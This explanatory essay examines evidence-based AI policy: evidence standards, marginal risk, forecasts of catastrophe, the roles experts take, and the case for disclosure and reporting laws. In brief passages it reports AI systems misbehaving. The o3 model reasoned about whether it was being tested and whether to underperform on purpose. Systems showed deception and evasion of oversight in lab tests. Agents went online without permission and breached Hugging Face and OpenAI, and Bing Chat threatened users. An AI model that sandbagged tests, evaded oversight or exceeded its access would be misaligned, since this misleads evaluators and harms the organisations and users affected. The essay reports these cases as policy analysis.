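# Evidence-based AI policy: how research on AI risks and policy advocacy relate

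## What evidence-based AI policy means

Evidence-based AI policy means letting scientific findings and systematic analysis guide what governments do about AI. Few people object to this principle, but many disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. This matters most when experts are divided over a risk that may not yet have hurt anyone.

Suppose a legislative committee is considering a bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bill would require developers, the companies that train these models, to test each one before release for its usefulness in making a biological weapon. One expert tells the committee that the models already coach beginners through laboratory work that used to take years of training. Another replies that nobody is known to have made a weapon this way, and that materials and hands-on skill remain the hard part. If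 the first expert is right, waiting for an attack as proof would mean acting too late, but if the second is right, the law would cost money and delay useful products for very little benefit.

### What counts as evidence

Medicine has the strictest standard for what counts as evidence-based. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment and not from who chose to take it. Reviewers then assess all the studies together. Under GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a widely used system, they rate their certainty in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if, for instance, the studies conflict or the people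 in them differ from the patients in question. They judge the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, so a panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients would otherwise die.

Economists can rarely run trials on whole economies, so they also count other things as evidence. A central bank, for example, sets interest rates partly using models and forecasts because it cannot observe next year's inflation, even though it knows many forecasts will be wrong.

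AI has no equivalent of GRADE. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the fullest attempt at evidence synthesis, which means weighing many studies, some of them conflicting, to reach one assessment. Much of the report concerns weaknesses in the evidence.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, are easy to repeat and compare. But a model can score well by exploiting shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, or because the test material was in its training data. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned models to sound warm. This made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

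Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and developers usually run them before release. One problem is that models now often detect that they are being tested. Evaluators found passages in the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, about whether a task was a test and whether to do badly on purpose.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of reported AI harms. Such incident data have the great advantage of coming from the real world, but they omit harms that victims are too embarrassed to report. Policymakers rely on expert judgement where tests and incident data are lacking, and experts disagree widely about the gravest risks.

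A medical reviewer would give most of this evidence a lower rating because it is indirect. It shows how a model performs in a test, but policymakers need to know what will happen once millions of people, a few of them malicious, can use it.

### The evidence dilemma and marginal risk

Bengio and colleagues call the committee's problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

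Acting on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence both carry risks. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most viewers still missed them. A legislature that had made labels its main defence against deepfakes because they seem cheap and obvious would have a weak law and perhaps less appetite for a second one. Research on biological weapons illustrates the risk of waiting. Early experiments found that AI gave people little or no extra help with relevant tasks, but the samples were small and the models were soon out of date. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A government that waits for a definitive study may find that newer models have replaced the one studied.

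Some descriptions of the dilemma give one half more weight than the other. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, warns in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. This warning omits the danger of acting badly. The panel has a reason to worry about delay. Its members call evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. If so, governments will not get the evidence they need just by waiting.

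Marginal risk is the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. A chatbot that lists the symptoms of anthrax adds none, since any library has them. Researchers measure marginal risk with uplift studies, which compare a group of people attempting a task with AI to a group attempting it with only the internet. Bengio and colleagues report that in a recent uplift study, models without safeguards gave substantial help beyond what the internet offered on harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon.

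The concept of marginal risk stops people from blaming AI for dangers that already existed, but it fits some risks better than others. A count of scams that used a cloned voice does not measure the marginal risk, since some of those criminals would have run the same fraud with an ordinary phone call. The possibility that AI systems escape human control has almost no baseline to subtract, since a search engine, for example, could not do that.

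### Which risks have already caused harm

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, covered harms that were already happening, including scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, biased outputs and privacy violations. The evidence was partial for the risks of biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking, large-scale job losses and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or requires extreme sacrifices.

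The 2026 edition does not line up neatly with that division. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects fell outside it. Nobody had found that AI bias was less of a problem. The writers wanted to complement assessments with a broader remit, including the UN panel's. They sort the remaining risks by how harm comes about (malicious use, malfunction, or the effects of widespread adoption), so a reader who wants to know how well supported each one is has to go through the chapters. For the risks most often in dispute, the position in February 2026 was roughly this:

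| Risk | What researchers have found | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | Documented cases, including executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors | Reliable figures on frequency and losses |
| Intimate imagery made without consent | 2.2% of over 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said someone had made such images of them | Comprehensive data on frequency and severity |
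| Cyberattacks | Developers' reports that criminals and state-linked groups use their models | A way to tell AI's effect from other causes |
| Biological misuse | Models that match or beat experts on many knowledge tests; mixed results from uplift studies | Large studies of what novices can do in practice |
| Loss of control | Deception and evasion of oversight in laboratory tests | Agreement on whether it is plausible at all |
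| Bias | Outside the scope of the 2026 edition | Outside the scope of the 2026 edition |

The evidence on hacking risks has advanced the most. Bengio and colleagues now place cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence, though they cannot say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. For the harms in the top rows of the table, "established" can mean only that researchers know they occur. Researchers often cannot say how common these harms are, which makes it hard for lawmakers to decide how much spending or restriction the harms justify.

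The evidence on loss of control has changed fastest. Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Even so, the team judged in February that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system, outside any laboratory. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either. People managed to stop the incident, and the panel also traces it to neglect of basic cybersecurity. One such case is not enough to estimate how likely a worse one is,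 but the risk is no longer purely hypothetical.

### One vocabulary, different governments

Politicians from both major U.S. parties have backed evidence-based policymaking. Paul Ryan, then the Republican Speaker of the House, and Patty Murray, a Democratic senator, introduced the U.S. Congress's *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019), according to National Archives slides (2019) with the same title. President Trump signed the act in January 2019. The Evidence Act, as it is usually called, requires each major federal agency to list the policy questions it wants to answer and the data and methods it will use. Each agency must also name an evaluation officer, chosen for expertise and "without regard to political affiliation".

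The act defines evidence narrowly, as "information produced as a result of statistical activities conducted for a statistical purpose". This definition suits an agency checking whether a job-training scheme works, but a test of one company's model, or an expert's forecast about the next model, would be hard to fit under it.

President Biden used the same phrase in a January 2021 memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021). He wanted to keep political interference out of federal science, and asked officials to consider a much wider range of methods, including randomised trials, pilot projects, ethnography and work with affected communities.

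Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), also invoked science when it told agencies to undo the arrangements they had made under Biden's memorandum. The order defines "gold standard science" by nine criteria: it is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, built to allow falsification, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results and free of conflicts of interest. Federal employees must weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent. In each agency, a senior appointee, usually a political one, oversees how alleged violations are handled.

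Few people would object to any of the nine criteria on its own, but the rule on precautionary assumptions is more contentious because it sets how strong the evidence must be before a policy is justified. An official worried about loss of control would have to show that the scenario is not "highly unlikely", and experts disagree about that. It is uncertain how much the rule binds AI policy, since the order lets agency heads decide whether it applies to their national security work and doesn't cover Congress or the states. But two administrations that set different standards of evidence could both promise to follow the evidence and still reach opposite decisions from the same findings.

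### Four roles for experts

Whatever the standard, lawmakers depend on experts to tell them whether the evidence meets it. Roger Pielke's *Making sense of science in policy and politics* sets out four roles an expert can take, which he first presented in his book *The Honest Broker*.

The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. A mathematician who studies why neural networks generalise, and never asks how a regulator might use the answer, comes close. Pielke doubts that researchers can keep to this role when they apply for grants, because they have to promise relevance.

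A science arbiter answers factual questions that a decision-maker needs settled. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, did this when it measured how well two models performed the tasks an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers. A science arbiter leaves others to decide whether a given score should stop a release.

An issue advocate uses evidence to argue for one policy and so narrows the options. In 2024, Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li were both issue advocates on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Bengio urged the state to adopt the bill, which the governor later vetoed, and Li argued against it.

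The honest broker sets out the range of policy options and the evidence on each. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which lists the flights and leaves the choice to the traveller. Bengio and colleagues come close to this role in their chapter on managing risk, which describes measures such as pre-release testing, incident reporting and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, gives the limits of many of them, and recommends no particular policy. Bengio appears here under two headings because the roles describe what a person is doing at a given moment.

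Pielke's scheme rests on two views of democracy, as a reviewer in American Scientist explains. He names one after James Madison, the fourth US president. In this view, interest groups compete, and scientists, like anyone else, lend their knowledge to one side or another. He names the other after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought experts should clarify the choices and let others make them. Issue advocates belong to the first view, and arbiters and honest brokers to the second.

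Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as though it were a scientific finding. A researcher does this by claiming that "the science" requires licences for frontier models, or that it forbids regulating them, because either claim depends on an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Pielke also thinks that one person can rarely act as arbiter or honest broker on a heated subject, and that committees do it better.

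Some scholars doubt that anyone can stand as far outside politics as an honest broker seems to. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the scholarly society 4S, revives the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of the "thoughtful partisan", who admits that all analysis serves some interests over others but still tries to help solve the common problem rather than narrow the choices. On this view, experts cannot be neutral and should tell the public whose interests their work serves.

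The debate over AI policy includes two disputes. One is about how much evidence a policy needs, and whether governments should wait for that evidence, pass laws that produce it, or act before they have it. The other is about whether researchers who study AI risks should also campaign for particular policies. The two disputes are hard to separate because legislators who cannot check an uplift study themselves have to decide whether to trust the person presenting it.

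## The case for strong evidence before binding restrictions

Some researchers and investors argue that governments should have strong evidence of a danger before they impose burdensome limits on AI. They think a restriction adopted without that evidence can easily do more harm than good. Most of them still want governments to act in the meantime. They want more research, and some want companies to disclose more.

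### The 2024 statement

In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Their example was rules that use the computing power spent on training to decide which models to cover. President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act both did this, and the group saw no solid evidence for the thresholds chosen. A law with the wrong threshold burdens harmless models and misses dangerous ones.

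The group expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and did not claim that AI was safe. They wanted an early warning system that would combine laboratory adversarial testing with reports of misuse after release. They also thought that transparency requirements would help, and that a registry of capable models might.

They proposed four milestones. Researchers would classify the risks, study the marginal risk of AI for each, and classify the possible policy responses. They would then draw up a blueprint matching conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about whether a capability will ever appear might still agree on what to do if it does.

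Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call these milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. The AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks drawn from the literature, already existed when the statement came out and arguably met the first milestone. Studies of marginal risk existed too. The critics worry that others could use such open-ended tasks to stall.

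This criticism fits the first three milestones better than the fourth. A blueprint that named a capability and a response would be specific, and Transformer noted at the time that it resembled the if-then commitments some developers had already made. But Bommasani and colleagues did not fill in those details. In July 2025, all seventeen and three new co-authors made more concrete proposals in Science, including legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. They still left for future work the question of which findings should lead to which actions.

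More importantly, the statement does not define "highly committal". A ban on releasing a model surely qualifies, and a duty to register one probably does not, since the group itself suggested a registry. SB 1047, which combined safety testing with liability for developers, fell somewhere in between, so two people could accept the principle and still disagree about the bill.

### Marginal risk as a test for new laws

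Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the most forceful opponents of SB 1047. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) points out that every computer system is already subject to rules that governments have developed over decades. He thinks they should depart from those rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. In his view, the early internet met this standard because it brought new threats such as worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, but SB 1047 did not meet it. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, reported that he told a conference the bill's liability rule would be like policing software developers and would break with 30 to 40 years of policy.

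Casado uses "marginal risk" in a stricter sense than most researchers do. For him it means a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy". If a model doubled the number of successful phishing attacks, most researchers would call that a large marginal risk, but it might not count at all under Casado's definition because fraud laws already cover phishing. Under his definition, an existing harm could therefore increase greatly without justifying a new law.

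He supports his case with failed predictions. Many people thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been used for years with little effect on security. Others warned that deepfakes would skew the 2024 U.S. presidential election, but he had not seen "a single meaningful example" of it. A year earlier, he had made a similar complaint to a Senate forum in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), objecting that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data.

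False alarms are a good reason to put less trust in the people who raised them, but they are weaker evidence about later models, which can do things that GPT-2 could not. Casper and colleagues compare reassurance from past false alarms to the record of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed on its tenth launch after nine successful ones. Casado also goes further than his evidence when he writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". He cites the 2024 statement to support his position, but it describes scientific understanding as "quite limited", which does not justify calling the risk small.

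The facts have also changed since December 2024, when Casado described the discussion of marginal risk as resting on "research questions and hypotheticals." In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents went online without permission and did things nobody had approved. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents worked together in swarms and also hacked OpenAI itself, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Casado's rule may still hold, since it tells governments to act once they understand a new risk. But these incidents make it much harder to apply the rule to hacking and conclude that there is nothing to act on.

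### Probabilities of catastrophe

People often offer a probability instead of evidence for the most serious risks. "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause catastrophe, entered mainstream debate in 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. A government that believed this estimate would consider almost any restriction justified.

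The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give no weight to estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, which they reissued in October 2026. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for this risk.

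The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call the reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in predicting whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

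A forecaster can also reason from a model of how the world works, as scientists do with asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Asteroid impacts are purely physical, but the danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

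That leaves the judgement of experts and forecasters. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that work well in geopolitics, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

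These differences would greatly affect a cost-benefit analysis. Multiplying each median by a population of eight billion gives about 240 million expected deaths using the experts' median and 30 million using the superforecasters'. Either total could justify drastic measures, even though both are based on guesses.

A government cannot use track records to decide which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters and a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. This barely affects her average score, because the two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred, and usually by little. If her floor is ε, her average score under the common logarithmic rule is worse by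 an amount on the order of ε², or about 0.0001. Chance affects scores far more than this, so if the forecasters answered different questions, an evaluator would need something like 1/ε⁴ of them, or a hundred million, to detect the difference. If they answered the same questions, much of the chance variation would cancel out, but the evaluator would still need around a hundred thousand.

The logarithmic rule also encourages high guesses. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster torn between 0.01% and 1% has reason to report 1%.

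Forecasters can fairly reply that words are even vaguer than numbers, and that numbers help with unusual events too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. People could check that forecast within weeks, but nobody will ever be able to score a forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of events that people can check, such as AI's economic effects. In the preface to the 2026 reissue in AI as Normal Technology, they call the institute's panel of AI experts, which Narayanan advises, extremely valuable. They object to policymakers treating estimates of extinction as if they came from "a validated model or method".

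This argument gives governments a convincing reason to disregard the 10% estimate, but no reason to believe that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they want policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay in AI as Normal Technology objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a restriction would raise it.

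### Justifying limits to the people who bear them

Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on the principle that a state owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not impose such limits because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An explanation matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than on others.

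They apply this to open models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run and modify. Suppose a government banned the release of open models above a certain level of capability. Much of the burden would fall on start-ups that had built products on such models and university laboratories that could not afford to train their own, and both could reasonably ask why. An expert estimate of a 3% chance of catastrophe would be a poor answer if the experts could not explain how they reached it. A test in which the model guided novices through making a pathogen would be a much better answer, because even a start-up that still disliked the ban could examine the test and dispute the result.

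This principle requires reasons that the people who lose out can inspect, but not certainty or even consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is less obvious if exposure to danger counts as a harm that the state allows some people to impose on others. People who might die in an AI-assisted attack never agreed to the risk, and a government that permits a dangerous product owes them an explanation too.

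### Institutions and resilience

The position had developed by late 2026. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the 2024 statement, founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, with Kapoor and Narayanan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think society will change more slowly, because people and organisations take time to adapt.

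Kapoor and colleagues chart opinion on AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to limit the use of AI. The essay's "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously. On medicine, for example, an enthusiast may predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be made faster.

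Narayanan and Kapoor expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a dangerous model is in the wrong hands. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected part of managing AI risk. Better disease surveillance and more secure software would be worth having even if AI added little to the danger, so a government needs less evidence about AI to fund them than to ban a model. This partly answers the charge that people who demand strong evidence are asking for inaction. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers are "drastically underinvesting" in protection against AI risks that are already well grounded.

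The main example in that essay is awkward for the position, though. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. The danger was well understood and the remedy was cheap, but governments mostly failed to prepare. If strong evidence did not get them to act then, a government that waits for strong evidence about AI may still not act once it has that evidence.

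Resilience helps against an attacker who has to get through a hospital's software or buy synthetic DNA, but it is less clear what would protect a society from AI systems more capable than the people defending it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of such systems. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

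### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for proof

Industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation before. Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding quotations and invite readers to guess which concern AI. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". In a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that the risks might justify precaution, "but current evidence suggests otherwise".

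S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay, later broke with the company. He wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

But similar wording does not prove similar motives, since an honest scientist with weak evidence would also call it weak. The tobacco industry was still playing up doubts when the doctor testified, after the U.S. Surgeon General had reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Fossil fuel companies misled the public although their own internal reports anticipated severe damage. By contrast, independent researchers still disagree openly about the gravest risks of AI. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, also makes the comparison with tobacco, but notes that some AI company leaders publicise the dangers of their own products. She adds the cynical explanation that they may want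 regulators to see them as the only people able to solve the problem.

The academics behind the 2024 statement have conceded part of the charge. They wrote in Science that evidence-based policy "has at times been co-opted to justify inaction", citing tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of failures to avoid. They now urge governments to produce evidence through policy instead of waiting for it. Casper and colleagues also concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, meaning rules on what developers may build or release. They object to using the same reason against process regulation, such as duties to document and report. The two groups are closer to each other on this than either is to Casado.

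One way to tell an honest demand for evidence from a stalling tactic is to ask what evidence would be enough. Transformer suggested in 2024 that people who refuse to name any finding that would change their minds may only want to prevent regulation. The 2024 statement proposed that researchers identify such findings. Casado asks for "a reasonable understanding" of marginal risk but does not explain how to tell when governments have reached it.

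### Whom the argument serves

Casper and colleagues also accuse the 2024 group of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of the seventeen authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, but the statement listed only their universities and research institutes. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale), and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl.). In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name any.

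These jobs were public. Brice, for instance, identified Li as the founder of World Labs when reporting on the statement. But a legislator who read only the statement would have thought all seventeen were purely academics. The Science article, published ten months after the fight over SB 1047 ended, properly discloses the roles of Li, Stoica and Liang. It also lists interests the critics had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting for NVIDIA.

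A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Narayanan signed the 2024 statement and is not one of the five, and anyone can check his and Kapoor's arithmetic about forecasters without knowing who pays the two of them. Interests matter more when readers have to take an expert's word. Most legislators have to do so when they hear that the science of AI risk is too limited to support a law, so they needed to know about the companies.

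"I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado said in December 2024, as Brice reported. He added that he should be a voice in the debate but should not drive it. According to Texas Public Radio, the founders of his firm, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have since joined Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, in founding Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation. Investors can use the academics' argument in ways the academics did not intend. When Casado cited "a highly respected collection" of experts in support of his position, he left out that they had also recommended more transparency from developers.

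## The case for laws that produce evidence first

A legislature that knows little about a danger can still pass a law that helps it learn more. Casper and colleagues argue that it should, and that ignorance about AI is a reason to regulate developers now. Much of the missing evidence is inside companies, which choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it. Even with more research funding, outsiders would not have learned what went wrong, because Microsoft had the records.

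### Process and substantive regulation

Process regulation limits how developers work, while substantive regulation limits what they may build or release. In food law, requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation, and banning an ingredient is substantive regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they write that "the exact opposite applies" to process rules, meaning that ignorance is a reason to adopt them.

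Uncertainty about a risk can make a restriction hard to justify and a test worth paying for, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm, and a $10 million restriction would prevent that harm. Doing nothing costs $5 million on average, so the restriction is not worth it. Now suppose a $1 million test would reveal whether the flaw exists. If the government requires the test and restricts the model only if the test finds the flaw, the average cost falls to $1.5 million: $1 million for the test, plus a 5% chance of paying $10 million. The test would be worth nothing if everyone already knew whether the model had the flaw.

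Mistakenly banning a model can also prevent anyone from gathering evidence on how people would use it, while a mistaken reporting requirement mostly wastes staff time.

A small change can turn one kind of rule into the other. A duty to test a model and publish the score is process regulation, but if the regulator adds a pass mark, it becomes a limit on what the developer may release. Many laws contain both kinds. The EU's AI Act makes developers document their models, but it also bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The case for evidence-producing laws supports the documentation duties, but the bans need a separate argument.

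### Fifteen ways to get information

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for regulators. A government could pursue any of them without first deciding which AI risks are serious. They fall into roughly four groups:

| Group | Objectives | What a government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A national AI governance institute | Which risks hold up under independent study |
| Documentation | Registration of frontier models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; monitoring reports after release; computing resources | Which models exist, what they can do and how people use them |
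| Risk mitigation | Plans to reduce risks; security measures; shutdown procedures; labels on AI-generated content | What precautions developers take, and where AI-generated content ends up |
| Accountability | Access to the documents; comparison of developers' documents in court; whistleblower protection; incident reports | Whether the documents are accurate, and what has gone wrong |

An institute provides the government with staff who can test models themselves and understand the documentation that companies are required to submit. Registration would cover models that a developer uses only internally, which outsiders might otherwise not know about.

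Most of the risk-mitigation duties require a developer only to describe its precautions, not to have any. A company with no procedure for shutting down its model could comply by writing that it has none. This keeps the burden low, and few companies would want to admit to having no such procedure.

The accountability measures discourage companies from treating the other measures as a formality. Regulators would see the full documents, with redacted versions for the public. A court could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, so a developer that skipped a test everyone else ran would have to explain why. Employees who knew a report was false could say so without losing their jobs.

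### Why companies avoid writing dangers down

Casper and colleagues do not expect companies to keep frank records voluntarily. If an engineer emails a manager about a flaw that later injures someone, the victim's lawyer can obtain the email and show a jury that the company knew. Casper and colleagues quote a guide from FindLaw, a legal information website, that warns companies about such emails, and cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 ruling on the Ford Pinto, as a case in which internal communication about a risk helped Ford lose. The safest course for a company is to avoid writing about the danger, which makes it less likely that anyone there will study it properly.

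A legal duty to document removes that option, since writing nothing breaks the law. Once a danger is on paper, ignoring it would look terrible in court, so the company has a strong reason to deal with it. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", for the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". A document is "discoverable" if the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see it.

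The mechanism is plausible, but the only evidence for it is general legal advice and a case about cars. Nobody has measured how much AI developers leave undocumented, and several already publish test results on some dangers without being legally required to.

A badly written reporting duty could make things worse. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that a company gains by assessing less if it must report only what its risk assessments find and the law sets no minimum standard for them. The 7D effect therefore depends on rules about what an assessment must contain.

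Some lawyers now give advice contrary to FindLaw's. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing for Swiss companies, advises them to consider the EU's five-year limitation period when deciding how long to keep technical documentation and logs. But a company can keep every log and still discourage its engineers from writing down their doubts.

### The six proposals in Science

The 2025 Science article by the academics behind the 2024 statement makes six proposals. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the aim was "to avoid being paralyzed" by a lack of good evidence.

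Governments should encourage developers to test their models before release and to bring in outside testers. Developers and testers should both publish who paid for the testing, how much time and access the testers had, whether they were free to disclose bad results, and what the developer did with the findings. Readers need these details to judge a clean result, which means much less after two days of testing than after two months.

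Major AI companies should have to tell the public, as well as governments, about their safety practices. In a 2024 index of 14 companies, most disclosed little about how they reduce risks. Journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to identify a harm, and they cannot use information that companies share only with governments.

**Monitoring after release.** In the same index, companies were least open about how widely and in what ways people used their models. The article suggests a database of harmful events, like the one the U.S. cybersecurity agency runs for attacks on critical infrastructure. When the article came out, nobody had set precise standards for who must report, what counts as an event, or who must be notified.

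**Protection for outside researchers.** Researchers often have to get around a model's safeguards to find out whether it would help a criminal. This usually breaks the developer's terms of service, so they risk a ban or legal action. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which is legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules and disclose flaws responsibly. Security researchers already have similar protection under U.S. federal rules. A safe harbour would stop companies from deciding who may criticise their products, but it would not give anyone access to unreleased models.

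Governments should add protections where the evidence shows they are needed, such as checks on companies that sell materials someone could use in a biological weapon. This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Such protections produce little new evidence, but they let governments do something useful while the evidence accumulates.

Researchers disagree even about what kind of evidence would show that frontier models make biological weapons easier to develop. The article recommends that governments organise ways for researchers to reach agreement, drawing on fields such as climate science.

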